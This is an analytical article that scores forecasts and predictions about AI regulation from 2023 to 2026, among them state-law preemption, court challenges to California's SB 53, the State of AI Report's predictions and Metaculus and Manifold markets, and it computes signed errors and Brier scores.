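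President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some leftover broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and directed White House advisers to draft a national standard for Congress. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force had to persuade judges.

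Two months before the order, the October 2025 State of AI Report predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The prediction about Trump was quite impressive, since the press reported the plan for an order only in November. No Supreme Court ruling followed, and the State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* lists the prediction as partially resolved.

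Joining the two events made the prediction much less likely to come true than either half suggests. Its probability was

P(hit) = P(order) × P(Supreme Court rules in time) × P(Court finds it unconstitutional)

where each probability assumes the earlier steps. Suppose an analyst in October 2025 thought an order 60% likely and gave the constitutional argument a 60% chance of winning. With no time limit, the two together have a 36% chance. But the report makes its predictions for the following twelve months, and a case normally has to pass through a district court and an appeals court before the Supreme Court hears it. If the chance of a ruling in time was 5%, the whole prediction had a chance of 1.8%.

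The wording created a further problem because the order does not ban state laws. A state that wins in court against the task force gets a ruling that its own law is valid, not a ruling against the order. The State of AI Report would also have accepted a Supreme Court decision against the order's "key applications", which helps a little. It acknowledges that court timetables suit one-year predictions badly and that this was known when the prediction was made.

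"Partial" is a fair description of the result, but it can't be averaged with other scores. On a forecasting platform, a question requiring both the order and a ruling against it would have resolved No, while a question on the order alone would have resolved Yes. The two halves also differ in direction, because the order was an attempt to remove constraints and a ruling against it would have protected them. The prediction has no Brier score because neither half came with a probability.

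### A court order against California's law

Two weeks after Trump signed the order, Good Judgment Open posted *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), a question on whether a court would stop California from enforcing any part of SB 53, its new law on frontier models. A temporary order or a settlement that prevented enforcement would count. By mid-February 2026 the crowd gave this a 72% chance, up from 59% a month earlier. The Justice Department had set up its task force in January, which may explain some of the rise.

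No court appears to have blocked any part of SB 53 by the deadline, so the question should have resolved No. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer published on 26 October, describes the law as in effect since January and mentions no ruling against it. More than a month later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described it as still uncertain whether the task force would produce any court ruling before Congress wrote a statute. If the question resolved No, the February forecast has a reversed signed error of −0.72 and a Brier score of 0.52, about twice the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

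The crowd probably gave too little weight to the number of steps, as the State of AI Report did. Somebody had to sue over this particular law, a judge had to grant relief, and the relief had to take effect by October. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the chance of all three would have been only 73%. A temporary order against one clause would have been enough, which was a reason to forecast higher than usual. But a forecast of 72% still required each step to be nearly certain, and in February the federal government had not yet gone to court against any state AI law.

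In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI had also challenged a California law, separate from SB 53, that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block enforcement of that law, and California asked the appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Anyone who confused the two California laws would have overestimated how much litigation SB 53 faced.

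Colorado's legislature rewrote its law before any court ruled. The version that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026 relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has helped make a decision about them. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Industry had attacked the original law from the start, and the state had already delayed it, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. Still, Colorado did weaken its law within six months of the order, and neither the injunction question nor the State of AI Report's prediction covered that kind of change.

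Other states, by contrast, were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a law aimed at the largest developers.

### Preemption by January 2027

Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) covers only laws passed by the Congress that ends on that date, so an executive order would not count. A law would count even if it overrode only a few kinds of state AI regulation or merely penalized states for regulating AI, and it could include federal rules of its own.

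In November 2025 the price was 38%, with six traders. That price may be from slightly earlier, because Manifold's copy of the page lacks a clarification that the creator added on 19 November. The latest price on record, from March 2026, was 24%, with 13 traders. Much of that fall can be explained by the shorter time left for a law to pass. If a law was equally likely to pass on any day, a 38% chance in mid-November would have shrunk to about 29% by mid-March.

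Less than a month remains. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that every major federal move in the past year had been an order, a framework or a proposed agency statement, not a statute. After the midterms, any bill unfinished in January will face a Democratic House. The question will therefore very likely resolve No, which would give the November price a reversed signed error of −0.38.

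In December 2025, five traders on Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025) gave a 34% chance that a much broader moratorium would be in place at some point before 2030. The market's creator would have counted the version that the Senate rejected. Executive action could also count, but only if it cost the states that regulate AI more than $10 billion.

In the table, "chance of removal" is the probability that the forecasters entered, and the signed errors are again reversed.

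| Question | Chance of removal | When | Outcome | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate passes a moratorium in 2025 (Good Judgment Open) | 3% | Probably after the vote | No | −0.03 | 0.001 |
| Moratorium of five years or more becomes law (Metaculus) | 0.1% | September 2025 | No | −0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Court blocks part of SB 53 by 10 October 2026 | 59% | January 2026 | Apparently No | −0.59 | 0.353 |
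| The same | 72% | February 2026 | Apparently No | −0.72 | 0.524 |
| Federal preemption by 3 January 2027 (6 traders) | 38% | November 2025 | Open | −0.38 if No | 0.144 if No |
| The same (13 traders) | 24% | March 2026 | Open | −0.24 if No | 0.058 if No |

The injunction question is the only strong evidence here that forecasters underestimated how well state laws would hold up. The two moratorium forecasts came too late to show anything, and a handful of traders set the preemption prices.

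Reversing the sign, so that a Yes counts as less regulation, may not work for the next preemption question. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's bipartisan draft, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Passing it in that form would clearly remove constraints. But on 19 November 2026 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. If such a law passed, a preemption question could resolve Yes even though the strictest state rules stayed in force and developers faced added federal duties everywhere else.

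## Expert predictions and longer-range forecasts

Most of the forecasts discussed so far had deadlines within two years and came from people who chose to take part on public sites. Industry analysts and invited panels have also predicted AI policy, sometimes as far ahead as the 2030s. Few of the longer-range forecasts have come due, but in June 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of new models, which is an early test of several.

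### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades each one a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses since 2018. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

A breakdown from July 2026 covers the predictions made from 2018 to 2024. With half credit for partly correct predictions, policy scored 67%, geopolitics 38% and industry 75%. The policy score is based on only six predictions, which appear with their grades in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

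| Made in | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An elected politician in the UK, US or EU backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 2023 | A generative AI media company faces an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial |
| 2023 | US or UK competition regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes limited progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
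| 2024 | Frontier labs change how they collect data once court cases near trial | Hit |
| 2024 | Early implementation of the EU AI Act is softer than anticipated | Partial |

These six predictions don't clearly overestimate or underestimate government action. Two were of action that didn't happen (the politician and the election investigation), one was of an investigation that did happen, and two were correct or partly correct that governments would do little. The sixth, on data collection, is about companies. The geopolitics score is even less relevant here, because its four predictions concerned Chinese research, a blocked takeover, defense startups and investment by foreign states.

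The 2023 prediction of limited global progress was right, since the commitments from Bletchley and Seoul stayed voluntary, but it was also fairly safe. The report itself points out that a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well while giving readers little information.

The grade for the EU AI Act prediction is more doubtful. The 2025 report appears to have first graded it a miss, as it did the prediction about a foreign state investing in an American lab. Both are now partials, although the report includes a promise never to revise verdicts quietly. If both had stayed misses, the scores would be 58% for policy and 25% for geopolitics.

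The justification for the partial grade is also weak. It rests on the Commission's phasing in of obligations and its reliance on a voluntary code for general-purpose models, but the phased schedule was already in the Act before the prediction was made. Much better evidence came in November 2025, a few weeks after the grading, when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The prediction was therefore right about the direction but slightly early.

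The report says bad timing is the most common problem with its missed predictions. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It graded that prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls.

Self-grading of this kind can show which events an analyst expected and roughly how many happened, but not whether the analyst was too confident. For example, two analysts could each get three of six predictions right, with one privately giving every prediction a 50% chance and the other 90%. Their Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.41, but their published records would look identical. The 2025 predictions have the same problem. They added another partly correct prediction to the policy list, about Trump's order against state AI laws, which brings the score to 64% across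 seven predictions.

### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI training, held a two-day workshop on policies for reducing AI risk. About 20 people took part, some of them subject experts and others professional forecasters from Metaculus. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a pause that society enforces to human extinction. Experts then named developments that would lead toward each scenario, and the organizers turned the most important ones into forecasting questions.

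On average only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus reports the median answers.

| US policy unless stated | Probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Biden's order required it in October 2023 |
| Limits on computing power for training by 2027 | 15% | None |
| Limits on how models can use their own programming interface by 2027 | 7% | None |
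| Chip firmware that tracks usage by 2028 | 7% | None |
| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | None |

The participants badly underestimated the chance of a reporting rule. Biden signed his order about six months after the workshop, so the 15% forecast has a signed error of −0.85 and a Brier score of 0.72. If the question required the rule to be in force at the start of 2026, the error would be only +0.15, because Trump had revoked the order by then. But participants who expected a rule within months and a repeal a year later would not have described that as a low chance of government action.

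The participants were mostly thinking about stronger measures. The workshop concluded that "meaningful" American policy, defined as policy that would reduce existential risk by more than a trivial amount, was unlikely before 2027. A duty to report training plans arguably doesn't meet that standard. Their low forecasts for the stronger measures look accurate so far.

Workshop participants repeatedly suggested that governments would act after a warning shot. They put the chance of American limits on training computation by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" occurred before then, and at 10% if it did not. The bar for a moderate catastrophe was low. A disaster would count if, for example, it drew a public statement of concern from the foreign minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The median estimate of the chance of one by 2030 was 80%.

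These answers don't quite fit together. If c is the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2025, then

P(limits by 2025) = 0.30c + 0.10(1 − c)

If the 80% chance by 2030 is spread evenly over time, c is about 33% and the formula gives 17%. That is higher than the 15% forecast for limits by 2027, even though two more years can only make such limits more likely. The gap is small and different people answered different questions, so a difference of a few points between two of the workshop's forecasts is not meaningful.

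### European experts in 2024

Participants in the 2023 workshop saw the most promise in limiting how models use their own interface, which might stop AI agents from improving themselves, and in banning the open release of powerful models. They gave the first policy a 7% chance and the two together a 5% chance. A year later, European experts also thought the policies they wanted were unlikely.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts on AI governance in mid-2024. They used a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, see the group's answers and revise their own until they approach a consensus. Ojanen and colleagues wanted to map disagreement, so they asked nobody to revise and let new people join for the second round. Twenty-two experts answered the first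 questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and nonprofits. Only two people from industry answered the first round.

The experts rated each statement from very unlikely to very likely and, separately, from very undesirable to very desirable. Most (86%) rated robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade as desirable, but only 28% rated it as likely. Nearly half (48%) found it desirable for governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models within a few years for safety reasons, while 46% thought this unlikely and 41% chose the neutral answer. About four in five expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

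None of these figures is a probability. The 28% is the share of experts who chose "likely" or "very likely". If all 22 had given global governance a 45% chance, perhaps none would have chosen either answer, and the share would have been zero. The study also reports "high" consensus (82%) that severe restrictions were "neutral to unlikely", but that category combines experts who doubted the restrictions with experts who had no firm view.

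The ratings are some evidence against wishful thinking, because the experts rated the desirable policies as unlikely. The experts also correctly identified a weak point in the EU's law. When asked what would keep the regulation from becoming outdated, 84% rated enforcement resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, a higher share than for any other factor. Two years later, most member states had still not fully designated their authorities.

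### Restricting the release of a model

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them when the United States, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

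Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model, which suggested that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They saw the EU's enforcement powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger. Others argued that companies' own restraint makes government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

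Unlike the 2023 workshop, this panel didn't expect governments to wait for a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, less than a third of the chance of a restricted release by 2030. Multiplying medians is slightly imprecise, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

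On 12 June, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the ban didn't count toward the panel's forecasts because Anthropic had already released both models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the ban essentially forced the models off the market, so it may have been harsher than many measures that would have counted.

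On 25 June 2026, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied, though it said this was not its preferred way to release models, and the administration lifted the limits in early July.

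This satisfies the question only if a government request counts as a restriction. OpenAI withheld the model from the general public at the government's request, on security grounds, but a White House official later disputed that OpenAI had needed permission. If the institute counts the request, the event came 15 days after the survey closed, and the median expert's forecast of a 25% chance by 2028 has a signed error of −0.75. Otherwise, the forecast is still open.

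In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Participants looked at how often the government had led comparable innovations, discussed the question and then gave estimates. Their central forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11 to 61%. A project would count as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. Delaying a release, as in June, would fall well short of that definition.

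On a similar Metaculus question, 93 forecasters in October 2025 gave a 12% chance that the group that builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will belong to a government project. The two figures can differ without either being wrong, because a tenfold speedup of research may come well before AGI and the Metaculus question doesn't specify the US government. Both figures lie within the workshop's very wide interval.

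### Open questions on international bodies

The oldest of these open questions is whether there will be an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee AI systems with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) opened that October with a deadline of 2030. In February 2025, its 69 forecasters together put the probability at 50%. By December 2025, traders on Manifold put the probability for the same question at 66%.

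Those figures are hard to reconcile with forecasts for the United States and China. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows a 16% chance, as of October 2025, that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, down from 20% a year earlier. Even if every such treaty created an agency, at least 34 of the 50 percentage points would have to come from scenarios with an agency but no such treaty. Other countries could set one up, but it could hardly oversee the most advanced systems without one of the two leading AI powers. In a copy from June 2026, 110 Metaculus forecasters gave a treaty limiting AGI a 5% chance before 2030.

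The Manifold prices are also inconsistent. In December 2025, about 20 traders on Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* gave a 64% chance of a watchdog with legal force by the end of May 2027. A similar market that month gave a 40% chance of a global organization responsible for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028. The rules differ, but the later deadline should, if anything, make the second event more likely, so at least one of the prices is probably far off.

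A less ambitious Metaculus question asks whether there will be a new international organization focused on AI safety, with at least three G7 countries, before 2029. The forecast was 52% in early September 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), and Metaculus had it at 40% in October. Six weeks of passing time should have lowered it by only about one point, so people must have changed their minds or new forecasters must have joined. By July 2026 it was at 35% with 86 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. Passing time alone would have lowered 40% to about 33%, so forecasters had stopped becoming more pessimistic. Forecasters on the page list American opposition to international oversight both as a reason for a lower forecast and as a reason for a higher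 one.

### Can high long-range and low short-range forecasts both be right?

Forecasters gave Congress little chance of regulating AI in 2025 but gave much higher chances to rules by 2028 or 2029. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows that on 18 August 2025 the crowd gave a 5% chance to a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026, and a 35% chance to a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029.

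A simple model shows that these two forecasts fit together. If an event has the same chance h of happening in every year, its chance of happening within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A 35% chance over the three years and five months to January 2029 implies an annual chance, h, of about 12%. Over the four and a half months left in 2025, the same rate gives 4.6%, close to the crowd's 5%. The match is partly luck, because the two questions cover somewhat different rules, but a forecaster can consistently doubt that government will act this year and think it quite likely to act within several.

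The same formula turns forecasts with different deadlines into comparable yearly rates. The table treats "by 2030" as the start of that year.

| Event | Forecast | When | Deadline | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty limiting AGI | 5% | June 2026 | 2030 | 1% |
| US and China party to an AI treaty | 16% | October 2025 | 2030 | 4% |
| Mandated US safety checks | 35% | August 2025 | January 2029 | 12% |
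| International oversight agency | 50% | February 2025 | 2030 | 13% |
| AI safety organization with three G7 countries | 35% | July 2026 | 2029 | 16% |
| Restricted release in the US, UK or EU | 50% | June 2026 | 2030 | 18% |
| US rules tighter for open-source than closed AI | 70% | August 2025 | 2028 | 40% |
| US law requiring cybersecurity around AI models | 85% | June 2026 | 2030 | 41% |

The 12% for safety checks is close to the 11% that Laplace's rule gave for a qualifying federal AI law in any one year. The safety-check figure could reasonably be higher, since a regulation or an executive order would also count. The last two rows each give a chance of about 40% a year, even though both outcomes would require Congress to legislate.

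The forecast on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, is the hardest to defend. Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* stood at 25% with ten forecasters in a copy from October 2024, and had risen to 70% by August 2025. The same crowd gave any federal AI bill just a 5% chance before 2026, so the 70% implies roughly a 44% chance, in each of 2026 and 2027, of a new law that is also stricter on open models. Some forecasters may have been thinking of general duties, such as controlling who has access to a model, that would be much harder for open developers to meet. A law with such duties might count even if it never mentioned open source.

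The cybersecurity forecast, which had 59 forecasters on Metaculus, is easier to believe. Even people who oppose regulating AI may want to stop foreign governments from stealing models, and Congress could add a short requirement to the annual defense bill. Still, a forecast of 85% allows only a 15% chance that the legislation fails for any of the usual reasons.

A constant yearly chance is only a starting point, because the chance might jump after an election or a serious incident. A low forecast for this year would then be compatible with a very high one for the next five. But a long forecast period doesn't always include a change of decision-makers. The safety-checks question ends on 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends, so it covers only his presidency.

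If only the time remaining has changed since August 2025, the 35% forecast for safety checks should now be about 24%, and the 70% forecast for open-source rules about 42%. A forecaster who still gives the original figures is implying that the yearly chance has risen.

### The 2026 events as a test

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing of AI models. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as following a reversal by officials alarmed by more powerful models. Under the order, a model that reaches a classified threshold for cyber capabilities goes only to the government for up to 30 days, according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days for its review.

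Participants in the 2023 workshop expected a warning shot to make governments act, as did Samuel Hammond in his bet on Congress. They were broadly right, although the shock came from what the models could do, and no catastrophe occurred on the scale they had imagined. Transformer's headline is less useful for judging foresight because it appeared after Trump had signed. The forecasters of August 2025 did not treat federal safety checks as inevitable.

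The order doesn't meet the terms of the question on mandated checks, because companies take part voluntarily. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) nonetheless calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Companies could find it difficult to refuse in practice. Fortune (2026) linked the limited release of GPT-5.6 directly to the order, even though the testing framework was not yet ready.

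The White House finished the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Because the text is secret, even the person who resolves the Metaculus question may be unable to tell whether a duty exists.

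Suppose a forecaster gave the question 35% in 2025 because they thought that was roughly the chance that the US government would start testing powerful models before release. By late 2026 that had largely happened. But if the system stays voluntary until January 2029, the question resolves No and the forecast gets a signed error of +0.35, as if the forecaster had overestimated what the government would do. If the question had been about testing in practice, the same forecast would have an error of −0.65.

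Events in 2026 suggest that the question on open-source AI will resolve "no". The government's interventions in June all concerned closed models, and Congress passed no law on open or closed models. Major labs also backed a campaign for American open-weight models, according to the State of AI Report, which makes a law singling out those models less likely. Unless Congress passes such a law in 2027, the 70% forecast will have a signed error of +0.70 and a Brier score of 0.49.

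## The cases scored together

Twenty of the yes/no questions from these cases have a reasonably clear outcome and a probability given before anyone knew it. On average, forecasters gave government constraint of AI a 30% chance, and it happened 35% of the time. Their mean Brier score was 0.148, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Some forecasts were still far too high and others far too low, and one question from 2023 accounts for about a quarter of the total Brier score.

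### Which forecasts count

The table covers only forecasts by groups. For each question, it uses the earliest probability recorded on the forecasting site itself while the outcome was still open. Three rows use the crowd's last forecast instead because no earlier one has a date. If a site had several markets on the same decision, the table keeps the one with the earliest price, or the largest market if the prices date from the same day. New York therefore appears once, with a January 2025 price for any AI safety law, although traders later bet on the RAISE Act by name.

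Counting only forecasts made while the outcome was still open removes some of the best scores, including the 99% on foundation models in the EU AI Act and the forecasts on the state-law moratorium made after the Senate vote. It also removes the market on a new EU agency, because the EU had already set up its AI Office when traders were at 32%. SB 942, California's labeling bill, is excluded because Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024, a day before the date of the copy showing 61%. The shutdown of the American safety institute is also excluded, but because two markets on it resolved in opposite ways.

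Three rows are scored from events rather than a formal ruling: the 2023 workshop's question on reporting rules, Manifold's option on deepfakes, and the question on whether a court would block SB 53. The deepfakes row is scored Yes because of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The RAND and Kalshi rows remain No because those sites did not count the Act.

In every row, "yes" means more constraint, so for the last two rows, which concern removing a rule, the forecast is the probability that the rule would survive.

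| Question | When | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | | | | | |
| Parliament's mandate before 16 June 2023 | June 2023 | 62% | Yes | −0.38 | 0.14 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | Last forecast | 16% | No | +0.16 | 0.03 |
| **US federal** | | | | | |
| Reporting of large training runs by 2026 | Spring 2023 | 15% | Yes | −0.85 | 0.72 |
| Major AI law by 10 January 2025 | By September 2024 | 8% | No | +0.08 | 0.01 |
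| New federal AI agency by the end of 2024 | By September 2024 | 13% | No | +0.13 | 0.02 |
| Ban on publishing dangerous models by the end of 2025 | By September 2024 | 43% | No | +0.43 | 0.18 |
| Limits on Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | Last forecast | 1% | No | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Restrictions on pornographic deepfakes | April 2025 | 75% | Yes | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Law substantively regulating AI before 2026 (RAND) | 1 May 2025 | 4% | No | +0.04 | 0.00 |
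| Law regulating AI in 2025 (Kalshi) | Early May 2025 | 45% | No | +0.45 | 0.20 |
| New broad export controls in 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 55% | No | +0.55 | 0.30 |
| Federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 (Metaculus) | Summer 2025 | 5% | No | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| **US states** | | | | | |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 20 September 2024 | 26% | No | +0.26 | 0.07 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 51% | Yes | −0.49 | 0.24 |
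| New York AI safety law in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 25% | Yes | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| US or California licenses for training before 2026 | January 2025 | 21% | No | +0.21 | 0.04 |
| **International** | | | | | |
| US–China treaty by the start of 2025 | October 2024 | 1% | No | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Canadian safety institute by the end of 2025 | After its launch | 86% | Yes | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| **Removal of constraints** | | | | | |
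| Biden's order survives intact | Last forecast | 11.5% | No | +0.12 | 0.01 |
| No court blocks SB 53 before 10 October 2026 | January 2026 | 41% | Yes | −0.59 | 0.35 |

### Averages and simple rivals

| Group | Questions | Mean forecast | Share that happened | Mean signed error | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 | 39% | 50% | −0.11 | 0.085 |
| US federal | 10 | 26% | 20% | +0.06 | 0.150 |
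| US states | 4 | 31% | 50% | −0.19 | 0.229 |
| International | 2 | 44% | 50% | −0.07 | 0.010 |
| Removal of constraints | 2 | 26% | 50% | −0.24 | 0.181 |
| All | 20 | 30% | 35% | −0.05 | 0.148 |

The EU and international groups have only two questions each, too few to draw conclusions about the EU or about treaties in general. The international score of 0.010 comes from two easy questions. Adding Kai Zenner's 50% on the AI Act's passage to the EU group would move its signed error from −0.11 to −0.24.

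A forecaster who knew in advance that 35% of these events would happen, and gave every question 35%, would score 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.228. The crowds clearly beat that score across the whole set, but within the two larger groups they barely beat the equivalent constant forecast. Giving every federal question 20% would score 0.160, against the crowds' 0.150, and giving every state question 50% would score 0.250, against the crowds' 0.229.

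Nobody could have known the 35% in advance, and the obvious substitutes, the shares of state and federal AI bills that become law, were below 10%. A forecaster who used these figures to say 10% every time would have scored 0.290, worse than always saying 50%. People write forecasting questions about bills that look like they might pass, so the base rate for bills is a poor guide to the base rate for questions.

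The probabilities look quite sensible when grouped by size. Nine were 20% or lower and averaged 8%, and one of those nine events happened. Six were between 21% and 45% and averaged 34%, and two of those events happened. Five were above 50% and averaged 66%, and four of those events happened.

If the crowds' probabilities had been exactly right, their expected average score over these twenty forecasts would have been 0.149, the mean of p(1 − p). Their actual average was almost exactly that. The match is partly a coincidence, because luck alone would typically move the average by about 0.04 in either direction. But the scores give no sign that the crowds were badly calibrated overall.

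Scored the same way, the forecasts by Zenner on the AI Act, Dean Ball on SB 53 and Neel Nanda on SB 1047 have an average Brier score of 0.12. Samuel Hammond's bet on Congress broke even at a probability of 67%, and including that as his forecast raises the average to 0.20. Ball and Nanda did better than markets did at the time on closely related questions, but each is remembered for one forecast, and people who were wrong have less reason to mention theirs.

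### How much depends on a few entries

The next table shows the same calculation for different versions of the set. "Near-certain" means a forecast of 5% or less, since no forecast in the set reached 95%. The last column is the score of someone who gave every event in that version the same probability, equal to the share of those events that happened.

| Version | Mean forecast | Share that happened | Mean signed error | Mean Brier score | Always the base rate |
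|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 questions | 30% | 35% | −0.05 | 0.148 | 0.228 |
| Without the 4 near-certain ones | 37% | 44% | −0.07 | 0.185 | 0.246 |
| Without the worst miss | 31% | 32% | −0.01 | 0.118 | 0.216 |
| Without either | 39% | 40% | −0.01 | 0.149 | 0.240 |
| Without the two worst misses | 31% | 28% | +0.04 | 0.093 | 0.201 |
| Earlier estimates for three questions | 36% | 35% | +0.01 | 0.188 | 0.228 |

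The largest error, the 2023 workshop's 15% forecast on a reporting rule, is based on answers from five or six people. Excluding it nearly eliminates the tendency to expect too little government action, and also excluding the New York forecast reverses that tendency. If the workshop question were read more strictly, its answer would be No, and the average signed error for all twenty questions would round to 0.00.

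Excluding the workshop question raises the federal group's average signed error from +0.06 to +0.17. The other nine questions have a mean forecast of 28%, and one of the nine events happened. Forecasters in 2024 and 2025 generally expected more federal action than occurred.

To address the weakness of late forecasts, the version with earlier estimates uses about 70% for the AI Act's publication, 40% for the survival of Biden's order, and 50% for a veto of SB 1047, the figure that prompted the forum post *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. These figures are rougher than those in the main table. They raise the crowds' mean Brier score to 0.188, which halves their lead over the base-rate forecaster.

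Even the unaltered average of −0.05 is too small to distinguish from zero. If the questions were independent, its standard error, the usual size of the luck in an average, would be about 0.09. Any true average from roughly −0.23 to +0.14 would be consistent with the table. The individual errors are far bigger, at 30 points on average. The mean Brier score is the square of the average signed error plus the variance of the errors around it:

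0.148 = (−0.048)² + 0.146

Almost all of the penalty therefore comes from being wrong about particular decisions, and less than 2% comes from a general tendency to expect too much or too little.

### Wider records

Comparing the crowds' 0.148 with the 0.207 that Metaculus reported in 2023 for its AI questions overstates how well the crowds did. Metaculus averaged each score over the life of the question, while the table includes three final forecasts. Replacing those three with the earlier estimates shrinks the gap from 0.059 to 0.019.

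The 2023 analysis also shows why sample size matters, even though it drew on 10,497 individual forecasts. The 0.237 that critics had quoted came from a subset of its questions. Metaculus resampled the outcomes, assuming its crowd was perfectly calibrated, and found that such a crowd would still score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A version of the crowd forecast that gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined forecast toward 0 or 100%, scored 0.182. Most of the markets in the table have no such version, and a few active traders may have set their prices.

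Metaculus has since focused on comparing people with AI forecasters. Its strongest human forecasters beat the best bots in all four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Those tournaments mix many subjects, so they give no separate score for questions about AI laws.

How a platform selects and weights its forecasters can matter more than any bias measured here. On 1 November 2025, Metaculus showed two forecasts for whether reporting requirements for AI models would remain at the end of the year. The original question stood at 5%, while a one-day copy with identical wording, which included bots and weighted all 106 forecasters equally, stood at 15%. That ten-point gap is twice the average signed error for the whole table.

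For AI capabilities, the closest comparison is a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the answers of 421 people. Most were fairly new to the field, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The last column below divides the change respondents expected by the change that occurred, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

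| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Expected change as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
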